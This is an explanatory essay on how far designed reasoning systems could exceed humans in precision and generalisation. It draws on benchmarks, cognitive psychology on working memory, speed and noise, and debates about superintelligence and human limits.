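# How far designed reasoning systems could exceed human reasoning in precision and generalisation, and what limits them

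## What precision and generalisation mean in reasoning

Reasoning means drawing conclusions, step by step, from what one already knows or assumes. People do this with brains that evolution shaped, whereas a designed reasoning system is one that engineers have built or trained to reason. It may be a neural network, a program that applies rules of logic, or some combination. Such systems already outperform most people on many hard problems but still make mistakes on some easy ones, and researchers disagree about how far they could eventually surpass human reasoning.

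Precision is how rarely a reasoner errs, per step and over a whole chain of steps, and how well its confidence matches its accuracy. Generalisation is using past experience to get new cases right, including cases unlike any it has met. A reasoner can have one without the other. A pocket calculator has nearly perfect precision but cannot generalise. A toddler who recognises a fourth dog after meeting three generalises well, but cannot yet count them reliably.

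### Deduction and induction

In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) define reasoning as the ability to draw valid conclusions and make inferences by applying logical principles. They look only at what a system accomplishes, not at how it works internally, so they leave aside whether a machine "really" reasons.

Inferences come in two kinds. In deduction, the premises guarantee the conclusion. For example, if all men are mortal and Socrates is a man, Socrates is mortal. In induction, the conclusion is at best probable because it goes beyond the premises. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deductive and Inductive Arguments* gives the example that most Greeks eat olives and Socrates is a Greek, so Socrates eats olives. Both premises could be true and the conclusion still false. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The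 Problem of Induction* points out that deduction alone can never support a weather forecast or explain why a car broke down.

Philosophers disagree about exactly what separates deductive from inductive arguments. Some say it depends on what the arguer intends. On that view, "Dom Pérignon is a champagne; so, it is made in France" is deductive for someone who knows that champagne comes only from one French region, and inductive for someone who uses the word for anything fizzy. The dispute matters little for measuring reasoners, because we can check whether the premises of any inference guarantee its conclusion.

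The number game can involve both induction and deduction. Players see a few numbers from a hidden set and judge which other numbers belong to it. As *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (2023) explains, the number 16 alone fits the squares, the powers of two, the even numbers, and even the set containing only 97 and 16. After seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64, people are almost certain that powers of two belong. They reach this rule by induction, so the four examples cannot guarantee that it is right. Suppose it is right, and a player must now decide whether each whole number from 1 to 100 belongs. This step is deduction, because the rule alone excludes 96 and no further experience could change that.

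A sloppy player might find the rule but misjudge three numbers out of boredom, while a meticulous player settles on "even numbers" and applies that without a slip. The meticulous player gets 45 of the 100 wrong, by admitting 44 even numbers that are not powers of two and leaving out the number 1. The sloppy player can fix the three mistakes by checking the list again, but more care would not help the meticulous player, who is applying the wrong rule.

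### Language models and reasoning models

Most of the systems that researchers now compare with people are language models. A language model is a neural network, in effect a long calculation with billions of adjustable numbers. During training, it receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. An algorithm then adjusts the numbers slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. After many such adjustments, the network can continue almost any text. Developers then refine it using example answers, people's ratings and tasks whose answers a program can check. When someone asks the model a question, software picks one token using the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The choice usually involves chance, so the same question can get different answers.

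A reasoning model is a language model that developers have trained further to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Typically, the model attempts many problems in mathematics or programming, a program checks the final answers, and the training algorithm makes the kinds of steps that led to correct answers more likely. Each new token depends on the text before it, so the model can use a partial result in later steps once it has written it down. Writing more text also uses more computation on the question. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes particular gains from this technique in mathematics, coding and science.

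### Three measures of precision

The per-step error rate is the probability that a single step of reasoning is wrong. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) defines its complement, step accuracy, by counting a step as correct if it follows properly from the state before it, even if that state was already wrong. Task accuracy is the share of attempts with no mistakes. If each step succeeds independently with probability *p* and no mistakes are corrected, the probability of completing *t* steps without a mistake is *p* to the power *t*. For 100 steps, that probability is 37% at a 1% error rate and 90% at a 0.1% error rate.

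Sinha and colleagues tested precision alone, using a task that required no planning or rule discovery. They gave models a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running sum. Among the open models they tested without written intermediate steps, all but the smallest did the first turn almost perfectly, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing fifteen turns without an error. Written steps made a large difference when models had to do many additions within one turn. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four additions without them, while its reasoning version, R1, managed over 100. These models are from 2025 and the absolute numbers are out of date, but the distinction between knowing a rule and carrying it out still holds.

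Consistency is whether a reasoner gets the same result when it tries the same task again. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) run each task several times, record the share of successes *p*, compute (2*p* − 1)² and average over tasks. A task scores 1 if the system always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Constant failure counts as consistent, as with the meticulous player, who would call 96 a member of the set every time.

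Language models show the same pattern. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) tested thirty-eight models on problems from a graduate economics exam in five rounds. On the unaltered problems, with no explanation requested, the models were right 55% of the time, but their consistency index was 0.86, or less than one change of answer per problem over the five rounds. Repeating a question exposes random slips but not a mistake that the model makes every time. Some tests therefore vary the question as well. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* presents a set of everyday questions meant to measure whether a model can solve a task, and slight variations of it, every time.

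Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. When a well-calibrated reasoner gives answers with 80% confidence, 80% of them are right. Rabanser and colleagues measure calibration by grouping answers by stated confidence and finding the gap in each group between average confidence and the share correct. They then average the gaps, giving more weight to groups with more answers. If the meticulous player is 99% sure of every answer but gets only 55% right, the gap is 44 percentage points.

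A reasoner can be well calibrated, though, without being able to tell which of its answers are right. Someone who knows only that seven of the numbers from 1 to 100 belong to a set can give each number a 7% chance and be perfectly calibrated, with no idea which seven belong. Rabanser and colleagues therefore also measure discrimination, which is whether a system tends to be more confident when it succeeds than when it fails. A reasoner with both calibration and discrimination can identify which steps to recheck, and in a long chain of reasoning that can matter more than a slightly lower error rate.

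### Two measures of generalisation

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) informally defines generalisation as the ability to handle situations that differ from those encountered before. By this definition, a sorting program proved correct does not generalise, however many lists it sorts, because nothing about a new list is uncertain. A program into which a programmer has typed the rule "powers of two" does not generalise either, even though it scores 100 out of 100, because the programmer did all the generalising. Chollet therefore distinguishes situations that are new to the system from those that are also new to its developers.

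One measure of generalisation is accuracy on cases that differ from the training data, but it is hard to specify how different they should be. Chollet's scale begins with local generalisation, which covers new cases from a familiar source, such as unseen photographs of cats and dogs for a program trained to sort them. Broad generalisation covers a whole category of tasks, including situations the developers could not foresee; the standard example is making coffee in a stranger's kitchen. Extreme generalisation covers entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with old ones. In the number game, a player who has practised on numbers up to 100 might have to judge whether 4,096 belongs to a set, then discover a set built on powers of three, then find a hidden rule for coloured shapes. It is hard to establish how far a problem is from a language model's training data, because the model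 has trained on so much text that a supposedly new problem may have been in it. Burnell and colleagues therefore ask for private test questions.

The other measure is sample efficiency, which is how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. Chollet argues that a score on its own is misleading because developers can raise a system's skill with unlimited training data. One player may need four examples, and another four thousand practice games, to reach the same score on the hundred numbers.

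Probability theory can measure how strongly an example supports one rule over another. If examples are drawn at random from the hidden set, the number 16 has a probability of 1/7 when the set is the seven powers of two up to 100 (1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64), and 1/50 when it is the fifty even numbers. Seeing 16 therefore favours powers of two by about seven to one. Four examples that fit both rules favour powers of two by (50/7)⁴, or roughly 2,600 to one. But the same calculation favours a set containing only the examples even more strongly. A player avoids that conclusion only by judging such sets implausible beforehand. Assumptions like this, which make a learner prefer some explanations of its data over others, are called its inductive bias. Without any, a learner could not generalise beyond its examples.

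Bazigaran and Sohn (2025), in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, found something close to this in o1-mini, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. They compared its answers with people's on 255 sets of one to four example numbers. Given one number, people extended the set to nearby numbers or to multiples, while the model mostly accepted only that number. With four examples, the model matched a Bayesian calculation that combines the evidence with prior assumptions about as closely as people did. Of all the versions of the calculation tried, the one without prior assumptions fitted o1-mini best and people worst. The model is old and the prompt encouraged a bare yes or no, so the experiment illustrates sample efficiency better than it describes current systems.

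When people can choose their own evidence, they often test too few cases that could prove their guess wrong. In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason showed 29 people the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had them propose further triples to find the rule behind them, which was any three increasing numbers. Six announced the correct rule at the first attempt, and 21 found it in the end. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026), which adapted the task for eleven language models, reports that Wason's participants who were right the first time had tested an average of 1.79 triples that contradicted their guess for each one that fitted it. For those whose first announcement was wrong, the ratio was 0.24. Models with a higher ratio also succeeded more often. Yet switching on written reasoning in Qwen3-32B raised its success rate from 33% to 41% even though its ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14.

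Errors in reasoning and errors in execution can also be counted separately. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) counts both for ARC-AGI-3, a collection of small games whose rules players must discover by playing. In 119 successful runs, language-model agents accepted 593 wrong conclusions about how a game worked, 451 of which they later corrected, and made 822 attempts that missed their goal. They carried out an unintended action only seven times, so almost all their errors were in understanding and planning rather than execution. The human players carried out 136 unintended actions and corrected all but two. The comparison between people and agents is loose, because these are totals rather than rates and a hand on a keyboard slips in ways that software does not.

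### Better than which humans?

A claim that a system reasons better than humans has no definite meaning until somebody specifies which humans, with what tools and how much time. In the earlier example of a hundred judgements, a person with a 1% chance of error on each gets them all right 37% of the time. If three such people vote and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong on about 0.03% of judgements, and the group gets all hundred right 97% of the time. With a computer they would hardly err at all. None of this helps if all three believe that the rule is even numbers. A group with tools is therefore very hard to beat on precision, but how hard it is to beat on generalisation depends on whether anyone in the group thinks of the right idea.

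Burnell and colleagues propose a baseline of adults from a demographically representative sample, with at least the equivalent of a completed secondary education, who work under the same instructions and with the same tools as the system. The system's result is the percentage of the sample it outperforms. They concede that even the 99th percentile of a practical sample would not capture everything people can do.

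Other tests compare systems with specialists. *TasteVal* (2026), which measures judgement in designing experiments, recruited 24 people with research experience in the subject of their task. At least two people attempted each task, with the same computing budget, time limit and AI coding assistant as the systems under test, and the best human attempt set the standard for comparison. The better of two experts sets a higher standard than the average expert, but a much lower one than a whole field would. The conditions participants work under matter as much as their expertise. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, requires developers to state how long the human participants had and what resources they could use, because a badly prepared human sample makes the standard artificially low.

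*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system at roughly the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. It defines artificial superintelligence (ASI) as a system that exceeds large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity, so a program that is superhuman only at the board game Go does not qualify. Both lie on a scale whose upper end is universal AI, a mathematical ideal that no computer can fully realise.

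The second definition must specify a date for the humans' technology, because people become more capable as their tools improve. Without a date, a group of humans could match any superintelligence by building one and giving it the problem. Genewein and colleagues therefore compare the system with tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. A superintelligence must reliably outperform them in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. They also considered a stricter test, under which a system qualifies once adding a large group of people to it no longer improves the results. They set this test aside, partly because it could wrongly suggest that people would then be superfluous, when people would still have to direct the system towards results they find worthwhile.

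## What limits human reasoning

Each member of a large group of experts thinks with one brain, however well the group coordinates. Psychologists have measured how much a person can hold in mind, how quickly they settle on actions, and how much random error enters their calculations. Most of the figures come from short laboratory tasks done without pen and paper, so they apply to unaided thinking from one second to the next, not to what a person can work out in a week at a desk.

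### Working memory

Working memory is the small store in which a person holds and relates items while thinking. Someone multiplying 47 by 6 in their head has to remember that 40 times 6 is 240 while working out 7 times 6. The traditional figure for working memory's size, seven items plus or minus two, comes from a 1956 review by the psychologist George Miller. Cowan (2000), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, argues that Miller offered the number mainly as a rhetorical device, and that people reach seven only by using grouping and other aids. In experiments that prevent the use of these aids, the average is about four.

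Cowan counts in chunks, which are sets of items with strong links to one another in long-term memory and much weaker links to anything else the person is holding in mind. The letters FBICBSIBMIRS are twelve chunks to a reader who sees only letters, and four to one who recognises FBI, CBS, IBM and IRS. Nobody can observe chunks directly, so experimenters try to keep each item a separate chunk. They may show more items than people have time to group, or have people keep repeating a word so that they cannot rehearse the list.

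*Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings* (Oberauer, 2019) tested what people forget as a list gets longer. Forty students saw lists of two, four, six or eight words, shown one per second, each in its own box in a row. A second after the last word, a question mark appeared in one of the boxes. In most rounds, the student then picked the word that had been there from a display that could include both other words from the list and new ones. Students made more errors on longer lists, but nearly all the extra errors were words from the list that had appeared in a different box. The students still knew which words they had seen but had lost track of where each one had been. Reasoning depends on this kind of link. Someone who remembers Ann, Bob and Carol but not who is taller than whom cannot work out who is tallest.

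Researchers convert such scores into a capacity by correcting for lucky guesses. The estimated capacity is *N*(*P* − *g*)/(1 − *g*), where *N* is the number of items in the list, *P* is the probability that a person answers correctly, and *g* is the probability that a pure guess is right. A student who picks the right word from a list of eight 56% of the time has a capacity of about four, as if they knew four of the positions and guessed the rest.

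The formula assumes that people either know a position or don't, which not everyone accepts. Cowan lists seven rival views, among them that memories fade with time rather than compete for space, and that different kinds of material have separate limits. According to *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*, researchers still dispute how to define and measure the limit. There is much less doubt that the capacity is small, or that people with more of it tend to reason better.

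The psychologist Graeme Halford's theory of relational complexity proposes a similar limit on reasoning itself, based on how many entities a person must relate to one another in a single decision. *Genetic Basis of a Cognitive Complexity Metric* (Hansell, Halford and colleagues, 2015) reports that most two-year-olds can relate two entities and most five-year-olds three, while the limit for young adults is four. One of their tests uses a Latin square, a grid in which each symbol may appear only once in any row or column. If the symbols are A, B, C and D, and a row already contains A, B and C, its empty cell must be D. If the row contains only A and B, and the column contains C, the answer is still D, but the solver has to consider the row and column together. The hardest puzzles require considering several rows and columns at once.

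Hansell and colleagues gave this test and two others to 787 twins and siblings, mostly in their late teens. The combined score correlated 0.61 with reasoning and 0.48 with working memory. The researchers suggest that a single limit on people's ability to relate things may constrain both. That is plausible, although the combined score accounts for less than 40% of the variation in reasoning scores.

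People get round these limits by chunking and by splitting problems up. Chunking can turn a distance and a time into one item, a speed. But anyone who treats speed as a single item can't see what would happen to it if the journey took twice as long without breaking it back into distance and time. Chunks also take practice to build, and the practice may not carry over to other material. Live Science's *Mind's Limit Found* describes a man who could repeat up to 80 digits in order but only about seven words, like everyone else.

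Splitting a problem means solving part of it, keeping the result and moving on. In a hard Latin square, for example, a solver might fill in a neighbouring cell first. But the intermediate results take up room in the same small store. Cowan gives this as a reason why people find it hard to compare each item in a stream with the one three places back, even though three items is below the limit. Writing the results down solves the storage problem, but splitting still adds steps, each of which takes time and may go wrong.

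### Speed

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that human behaviour carries about 10 bits of information per second. A bit is the information that settles a choice between two equally likely options. Their main example is an advanced typist copying a manuscript at 120 words a minute, or ten keystrokes a second. If thirty keys were equally likely, each keystroke would carry nearly five bits. But English is so predictable that someone who has read the text so far has only about one bit of uncertainty about the next letter, so ten keystrokes a second carry about 10 bits. Meister told the neuroscience magazine The Transmitter that this amounts to about a thousand different strings of letters the typist could produce in the next second. Typists slow down sharply when they copy random letters, which shows that they rely on the predictability of English.

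People process information at only about 10 bits per second, even when their fingers are not slowing them down. In blindfolded speedcubing, competitors study a scrambled Rubik's cube, put on a blindfold and solve it from memory. A cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ arrangements, so identifying one takes 65 bits. A recent record holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds, or roughly 12 bits per second, and took only slightly longer to make the moves. The figure of 10 is rough, since rates for other activities range from 5 bits per second for memorising strings of ones and zeros to 50 for recognising objects. All these rates are tiny compared with the 1.6 billion bits per second that Zheng and Meister calculate for the light-sensitive cone cells of one eye.

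The estimate counts only differences that matter to the task. Whether a typist takes 91 or 92 milliseconds over a keystroke adds nothing, because the text is the same. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei objected in The New York Times (2024) that the estimate leaves out the unconscious control that lets people stand and walk. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, adds that measurements of behaviour cannot rule out a faster stream of plans or meanings inside the head, and treats its speed as an open question.

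The figure also does not measure how much thought goes into a choice. A chess player who picks one of thirty legal moves produces about five bits, whether the move takes a second or ten minutes. The player who thinks for ten minutes therefore has a bit rate hundreds of times lower, even though they probably play better.

People seem to pursue only one line of thought at a time, which limits their reasoning. Zheng and Meister note that even chess grandmasters examine possible moves one after another, although a player who could examine them all at once would have a great advantage. They find no convincing explanation for this limit in the brain's hardware. A single neuron in the cortex can transmit about 10 bits per second, as much as a person's entire behaviour. One realistic simulation of a decision-making circuit needed only 2,000 neurons, and hundreds of such circuits would fit into a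 square millimetre of cortex. They consider the possibility that brains first evolved to steer an animal that could only be in one place at a time, and that thinking inherited the same restriction. If so, reasoning itself does not require the restriction, but nobody has yet shown how the brain imposes it.

### Noise and bias

People also make random errors in inference itself, separate from errors in perception or movement. Drugowitsch, Wyart and colleagues (2016), in *Computational Precision of Mental Inference as Critical Source of Human Choice Suboptimality*, measured this noise with a card game. Participants watched between 2 and 16 cards, each showing a striped pattern, at about three a second, and then said which of two decks they came from. One deck favoured stripes that leaned 45 degrees one way and the other favoured the opposite lean, but both varied so much that a single card was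 weak evidence. An ideal player would work out how strongly each card favoured each deck, add up the evidence and choose the deck with the larger total.

In this game, the randomness in people's choices grew almost in proportion to the number of cards. Errors in responding should not produce that growth, because a response happens only once per round, whether the round has two cards or sixteen. Errors in seeing could produce it only if participants had a threshold of about 21 degrees for telling tilts apart, but their threshold was 2.4 degrees when the researchers asked about the last card alone. A model that allowed for errors in seeing, inferring and responding attributed 89% of the variability to inference in one experiment and 96% in another. These percentages are shares of the deviation from ideal play and don't measure its size. Inference errors alone led people away from the ideal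 choice in about 13% to 16% of rounds.

Some of those errors could have been systematic rather than random. To find out, Drugowitsch and colleagues ran another experiment in which every sequence appeared twice, without telling the participants. A bias pushes people towards the same answer both times, whereas random error often produces two different answers. About two-thirds of the deviation was random. In the game with two decks, this randomness alone made people lose 29% of the information in each card.

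People are inconsistent even when they have time to reflect. *Noise in Cognition* (Sanborn, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies in which people chose between gambles with the odds and prizes shown. When offered the same pair of similarly valuable gambles a second time, people reversed their choice in about 25% of cases. They did so in only about 2% to 5% of cases when one gamble was better in every respect, so pressing the wrong button cannot explain most of the reversals.

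People also fail to allow for noise in their own reasoning. In *Human noise blindness drives suboptimal cognitive inference*, Herce Castañón, Moran and colleagues (2019) asked participants to judge the average tilt of eight striped patterns. They made the task harder either by making the patterns faint, and so harder to see, or by making the tilts more varied, and so harder to average. Both changes reduced accuracy by about the same amount, but participants were more confident with the varied patterns than with the faint ones. When they could opt out of a judgement and be rewarded as if they were right 75% of the time, they did so less often with the varied patterns. They also relied less than usual on a hint about the likely answer when the patterns were varied, although they should have relied on it more. People are therefore badly calibrated about their own inferences, which limits precision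 because they may not recheck the steps that most need it.

Other errors are systematic. In the card game, participants gave too much weight to recent cards and to tilts close to horizontal or vertical. With two decks, these habits accounted for 72% of the systematic part of the deviation. In deduction, a well-known systematic error is belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. "All metals conduct electricity; copper conducts electricity; so copper is a metal" may look sound because copper is a metal. But the same form of argument, with salt water in place of copper, leads to the false conclusion that salt water is a metal.

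Random error may be useful, however. Sanborn and colleagues propose that the brain explores possible explanations by sampling. In such a procedure, the reasoner starts from one hypothesis, changes it at random and usually keeps the change if the new version fits better, but occasionally accepts a worse one. Without these random moves, the reasoner could get stuck on the first hypothesis that fits better than its close neighbours. As evidence, Sanborn and colleagues note that people's successive estimates tend to resemble each other, with occasional large jumps, as in some sampling procedures. Simple random error would not produce this pattern.

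This is a good argument for randomness in coming up with ideas, but a weaker one for randomness in weighing them. Players of the card game know both decks from the start, so they have no new hypothesis to discover and the noise only lowers their scores. Perhaps the brain can't have one kind of randomness without the other, but a reasoner that could confine randomness to the search for ideas would keep the benefit and avoid much of the harm.

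### How limits shape human intelligence

In *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, Griffiths (2020) traces many of people's strengths to limits on time, computation and communication. Artificial systems need not share any of these limits.

People have little time to learn. To survive, they must learn to recognise dangers such as tigers from few examples, and even a long life contains less than a million hours of experience. Griffiths compares this with GPT-3, a language model from 2020 that trained on over 400 billion tokens, about as many words as a person could say by speaking continuously for 5,000 years. People can't get that much data, so they need inductive biases that favour the right answers. Some of these biases evolved over many generations, in effect giving people knowledge that they wouldn't have time to learn themselves.

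Limited computation explains why people break problems into parts. A Rubik's cube can be solved from any position in 20 moves or fewer, but the shortest solutions have little structure, and storing them takes a gigantic table. The fastest human solvers use around 50 moves. They memorise a few dozen to a few hundred short sequences and work towards subgoals, such as completing one side. Their solutions are more than twice as long as necessary, but the method fits in a booklet. A reasoner with enough computation could plan the whole solution without subgoals, and its moves might then look strange to people, as Go experts have said of the moves of some AI systems.

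The third constraint is that people cannot copy the contents of one brain into another. Language, teaching and writing partly make up for this. They let a Go player learn from games played centuries ago, and let a group divide up work that is too much for any one member. Griffiths sees cumulative culture, in which each generation builds on what earlier ones learned, as a response to this limit.

This account is persuasive about why such abilities are useful but incomplete about why humans in particular have them. Griffiths acknowledges that the same constraints apply to all animals, and a gazelle has even less time to learn than a child does. The limits create a need for language or subgoals, but something else must explain why people were able to meet that need.

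### Limits of brains and limits of any finite reasoner

Some of these constraints come from human biology, not from any known principle of reasoning. They include the limit of four chunks, the 29% loss per card, the lifespan of less than a million hours, the barrier between one brain and another, and probably the restriction to one line of thought.

Most of these figures reflect more general limits that different hardware could relax but not remove. Any physical reasoner has finite memory. Even one that could relate ten variables at once would face over a million combinations if each variable had four possible values, compared with 256 for four variables. Any reasoner that has to act before it has finished calculating must decide which calculations are worth the time. Separate reasoners also need some way to exchange what they know.

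Some apparent defects of the brain may also be sensible responses to limits of this kind. *Resource-rational account of sequential effects in human prediction* derives the best way to learn from a sequence under a penalty, λ, for holding precise beliefs. An ideal learner multiplies its prior belief by the likelihood of each new observation. With the penalty, the best policy is to raise both to the power 1/(λ + 1) first, which makes every belief a little vaguer than the evidence warrants. If λ is 0.25, the power is 0.8, and each new observation reduces the influence of all earlier ones by 20%. After five more observations, an old one has about a third of the weight of the newest. This resembles the extra weight that people gave to recent cards, and it follows from the penalty alone, whether the learner runs on neurons or silicon. A system that could hold precise beliefs more easily would have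 a smaller λ and a weaker bias.

Limited data is the constraint that depends least on hardware. A machine can train on more text than anyone could read, but Griffiths points out that data is scarce in cosmology and particle physics, and that some software has to adapt to a new user before the user gives up on it. In such cases a machine, much like a person, has to make up for missing evidence with good assumptions.

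## The argument that designed systems would escape these limits, and the objections

If several of the limits on human reasoning come from biology, a system without that biology might reason better. Writers on AI have often made this argument, usually as a list of advantages with most of the logic left implicit. In full, it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Evolution produced the human brain under tight restrictions on size, energy use, signal speed and reliability.
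2. These restrictions make people reason less well than they otherwise could.
3. The restrictions belong to biology, and reasoning itself does not require them.
4. Engineers can build a system that is free of them and otherwise reasons at least as well as people do.
5. Therefore, engineers can build a system that reasons better than people.

The short essay *Plenty of Room Above Us* presents the human level of intelligence as an accident of slow neurons and the size of skull that fits through a primate's birth canal. In *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, the blogger Kaura adds that smaller, more densely packed neurons seem to process complex information better, but that neurons in the human cortex are already close to the size at which random electrical events would make them misfire. This trade-off comes from the chemistry of cells rather than from reasoning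 itself.

The first three premises are fairly safe, at least for some of the restrictions. Most of the disagreement is about whether engineers can remove the restrictions and still match people in every other way. For example, a pocket calculator has none of these restrictions, but it can do little besides arithmetic.

### What each advantage would improve

Sotala's *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (2012) groups the possible advantages into better hardware, self-improvement, co-operation and freedom from human biases. The philosopher Nick Bostrom listed ten in *Superintelligence* (2014), and AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reproduces his list. Genewein and colleagues list six, all of which grow as computers improve. The lists overlap heavily, and they mix advantages that would improve reasoning with advantages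 that would only produce more of it.

Speed alone only increases the amount of work done. Bostrom puts the peak firing rate of a neuron at about 200 times a second, compared with 2 billion cycles a second for a microprocessor. In under a second, a brain can complete at most about a hundred operations in sequence, and it compensates by doing very many at once. Sotala points out that a mind running 10% faster gains more than a month every year. Such a mind still makes the same mistakes, so speed improves precision only if the reasoner uses the time it saves to check its work.

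Adding processors does not always increase speed, either. Sotala cites Amdahl's law, under which a task runs 1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*) times as fast if *n* processors can share a fraction *f* of it. If they can share 95% of the task, a thousand processors make it 19.6 times faster, and adding more can never make it more than 20 times faster. In a chain of reasoning where each step depends on the result of the one before, very little can be shared.

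Better memory could improve both precision and generalisation. A reasoner that never forgets which item was where avoids the most common error in Oberauer's word-list tasks. It may also discover rules that people miss, because someone who can relate only four variables at once will struggle to find a rule that relates eight. Bostrom suggests that a larger working memory might let a machine grasp intuitively what people can handle only by plodding calculation, but he warns against comparing human working memory directly with a computer's. Storing more items is easy, but the number of possible combinations grows so fast that a system with room for forty items would still need a way to pick out the ones worth considering.

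Copying a trained program mostly increases the amount of work that can be done. A person needs two or three decades of upbringing and education before doing most kinds of skilled work, but copying a trained program takes only as long as copying its files. Copying also improves precision somewhat, because developers can restore a saved copy to avoid anything like fatigue, and can take the most common answer from several copies. But copies that share a mistaken idea will tend to give the same wrong answer, so copying does little for generalisation unless chance or instructions lead the copies to try different ideas.

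Sharing experience does help generalisation, because it gives each learner more examples. Bostrom imagines a billion copies of a program that once an hour pool everything they have learned. Each copy would then meet fewer situations that were new to it, but it would not learn more from each example. Genewein and colleagues note that records of someone else's actions are sometimes not enough to learn what causes what. If doctors give a helpful drug mainly to their sickest patients, a system that only reads the records may conclude that the drug kills people. It could find out that the drug helps if it chose the treatments itself.

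Editability, the ability to change how a system works, could improve precision and generalisation the most, because it allows inductive biases and systematic errors to be changed directly. Sotala describes how people asked to predict a company's growth tend to answer the easier question of how fast it has grown so far. A system that could edit its own habits might stop doing this. Better methods can also improve performance more than better hardware. On one benchmark for production planning, performance improved about 43 million-fold between 1988 and 2003, with faster hardware contributing a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms a factor of about 43,000.

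But someone, or the system itself, has to know what to change. Anyone with access to a language model can change its billions of numbers, but finding the change that would fix a particular bad habit of reasoning is much harder. Sotala accepts that many of the advantages shrink if minds prove hard to understand and modify.

Bostrom also mentions that transistors are more reliable than neurons. This should help precision, but reliable parts do not guarantee reliable reasoning. Language models run on chips that almost never miscalculate, yet DeepSeek-V3 failed at four additions when it could not write out its steps. The chips correctly carried out a faulty procedure that the model had learned in training.

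### Paper, computers and organisations

One objection is that people have already escaped many of these limits. They store intermediate results on paper, leave calculations to computers and form organisations whose members together know more than any one of them does. Sotala cites James Bach's view that companies, universities and governments are already intelligent agents more powerful than any individual, so human-level AI would add to their power without changing its nature.

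Paper helps people store information much more than it helps them think. To relate two facts in their notes, they have to bring both back into working memory. Reading is also slow. A person needs many hours to read a long book, while current language models can take in several books in seconds. Organisations have a similar weakness. Sotala notes that adding people lets a group do more things at once but does not speed up any one line of thought. Large groups also lose efficiency as they grow, and can develop their own biases, such as groupthink.

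Unlike paper, computers do part of the reasoning, so they are poor evidence against the argument. The more reasoning a person hands over to a computer, the closer the pair comes to being a designed reasoning system that includes a human. The objection still matters for measuring how far designed systems could surpass people, because they have less room to do so when people have tools.

### No single scale of intelligence

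The writer Kevin Kelly argues in The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase, because intelligence has many dimensions and different minds are good at different ones. A squirrel can remember the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no person could do, but nobody thinks squirrels are smarter than people.

The computer scientist Ed Felten replies with a baseball example in CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*. Playing centre field takes many separate skills, such as running, throwing and hitting, and every major-league centre fielder is far better at it than Felten because they surpass him in all of them. In the same way, one mind can be more intelligent than another if it is better in every dimension. Felten expects machines to overtake people gradually, in one dimension after another. Precision and generalisation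 are separate dimensions, so researchers can compare a system with people on each without first agreeing on an overall scale of intelligence.

Kelly's second argument is that no mind could be better at everything, because all design involves trade-offs and a mind that does everything will do each thing less well than a specialist. Kaura answers that the trade-offs in human thinking come mostly from biology. Brains have to save energy, shed heat and handle the social life of an ape, and a designed system could give up those tasks in exchange for better reasoning. Kaura also points out that people who are good at one kind of thinking tend to be good at others, which we wouldn't expect if the abilities competed.

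The correlations between abilities are weaker evidence against trade-offs than they seem. People with large houses also tend to have expensive cars, but anyone with a fixed income still has to choose how much to spend on each. Similarly, some people may have more of whatever all the abilities draw on. The point about biology does not depend on these correlations. If humans use some of their resources for things that reasoning does not need, a system with the same resources could reason better even if every trade-off Kelly describes is real.

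Kelly also asks what evidence there is that people are not already at the maximum. François Chollet has claimed that people are near the optimum, although the claim depends on what the best possible learner would be like. For some tasks, there is direct evidence that people fall short. In the card game that Drugowitsch and colleagues used, anyone can calculate the ideal choice from the cards, and people regularly missed it.

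### Universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch, who founded quantum computing, believes that machines could equal people but never be fundamentally more intelligent. A computer is universal if it can run any program, given enough time and memory. In *David Deutsch*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he says that brains are universal in this sense, so the only hardware limits on people are speed and memory. People could add more of both with the same technology that machines use. He concludes that people could eventually reach any explanation that a machine could.

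Deutsch's claim is about what people could eventually understand, so even if he is right, two universal reasoners can still differ enormously in precision and generalisation. He acknowledges that speed matters in practice. One of his examples is the travelling salesman problem, the search for the shortest route through a set of cities. People would need longer than the age of the universe to solve some versions of it.

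Patel also doubts that people could expand their memory and speed so easily. Machines keep their advantage until people do, and people expanded in this way would be partly designed systems themselves. In a discussion on the forum LessWrong, *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, one contributor questions whether people are universal at all. Only a machine with unlimited memory can run every program, so limited memory also limits which ideas a mind can entertain. AI systems have finite memories too, but theirs may be much larger.

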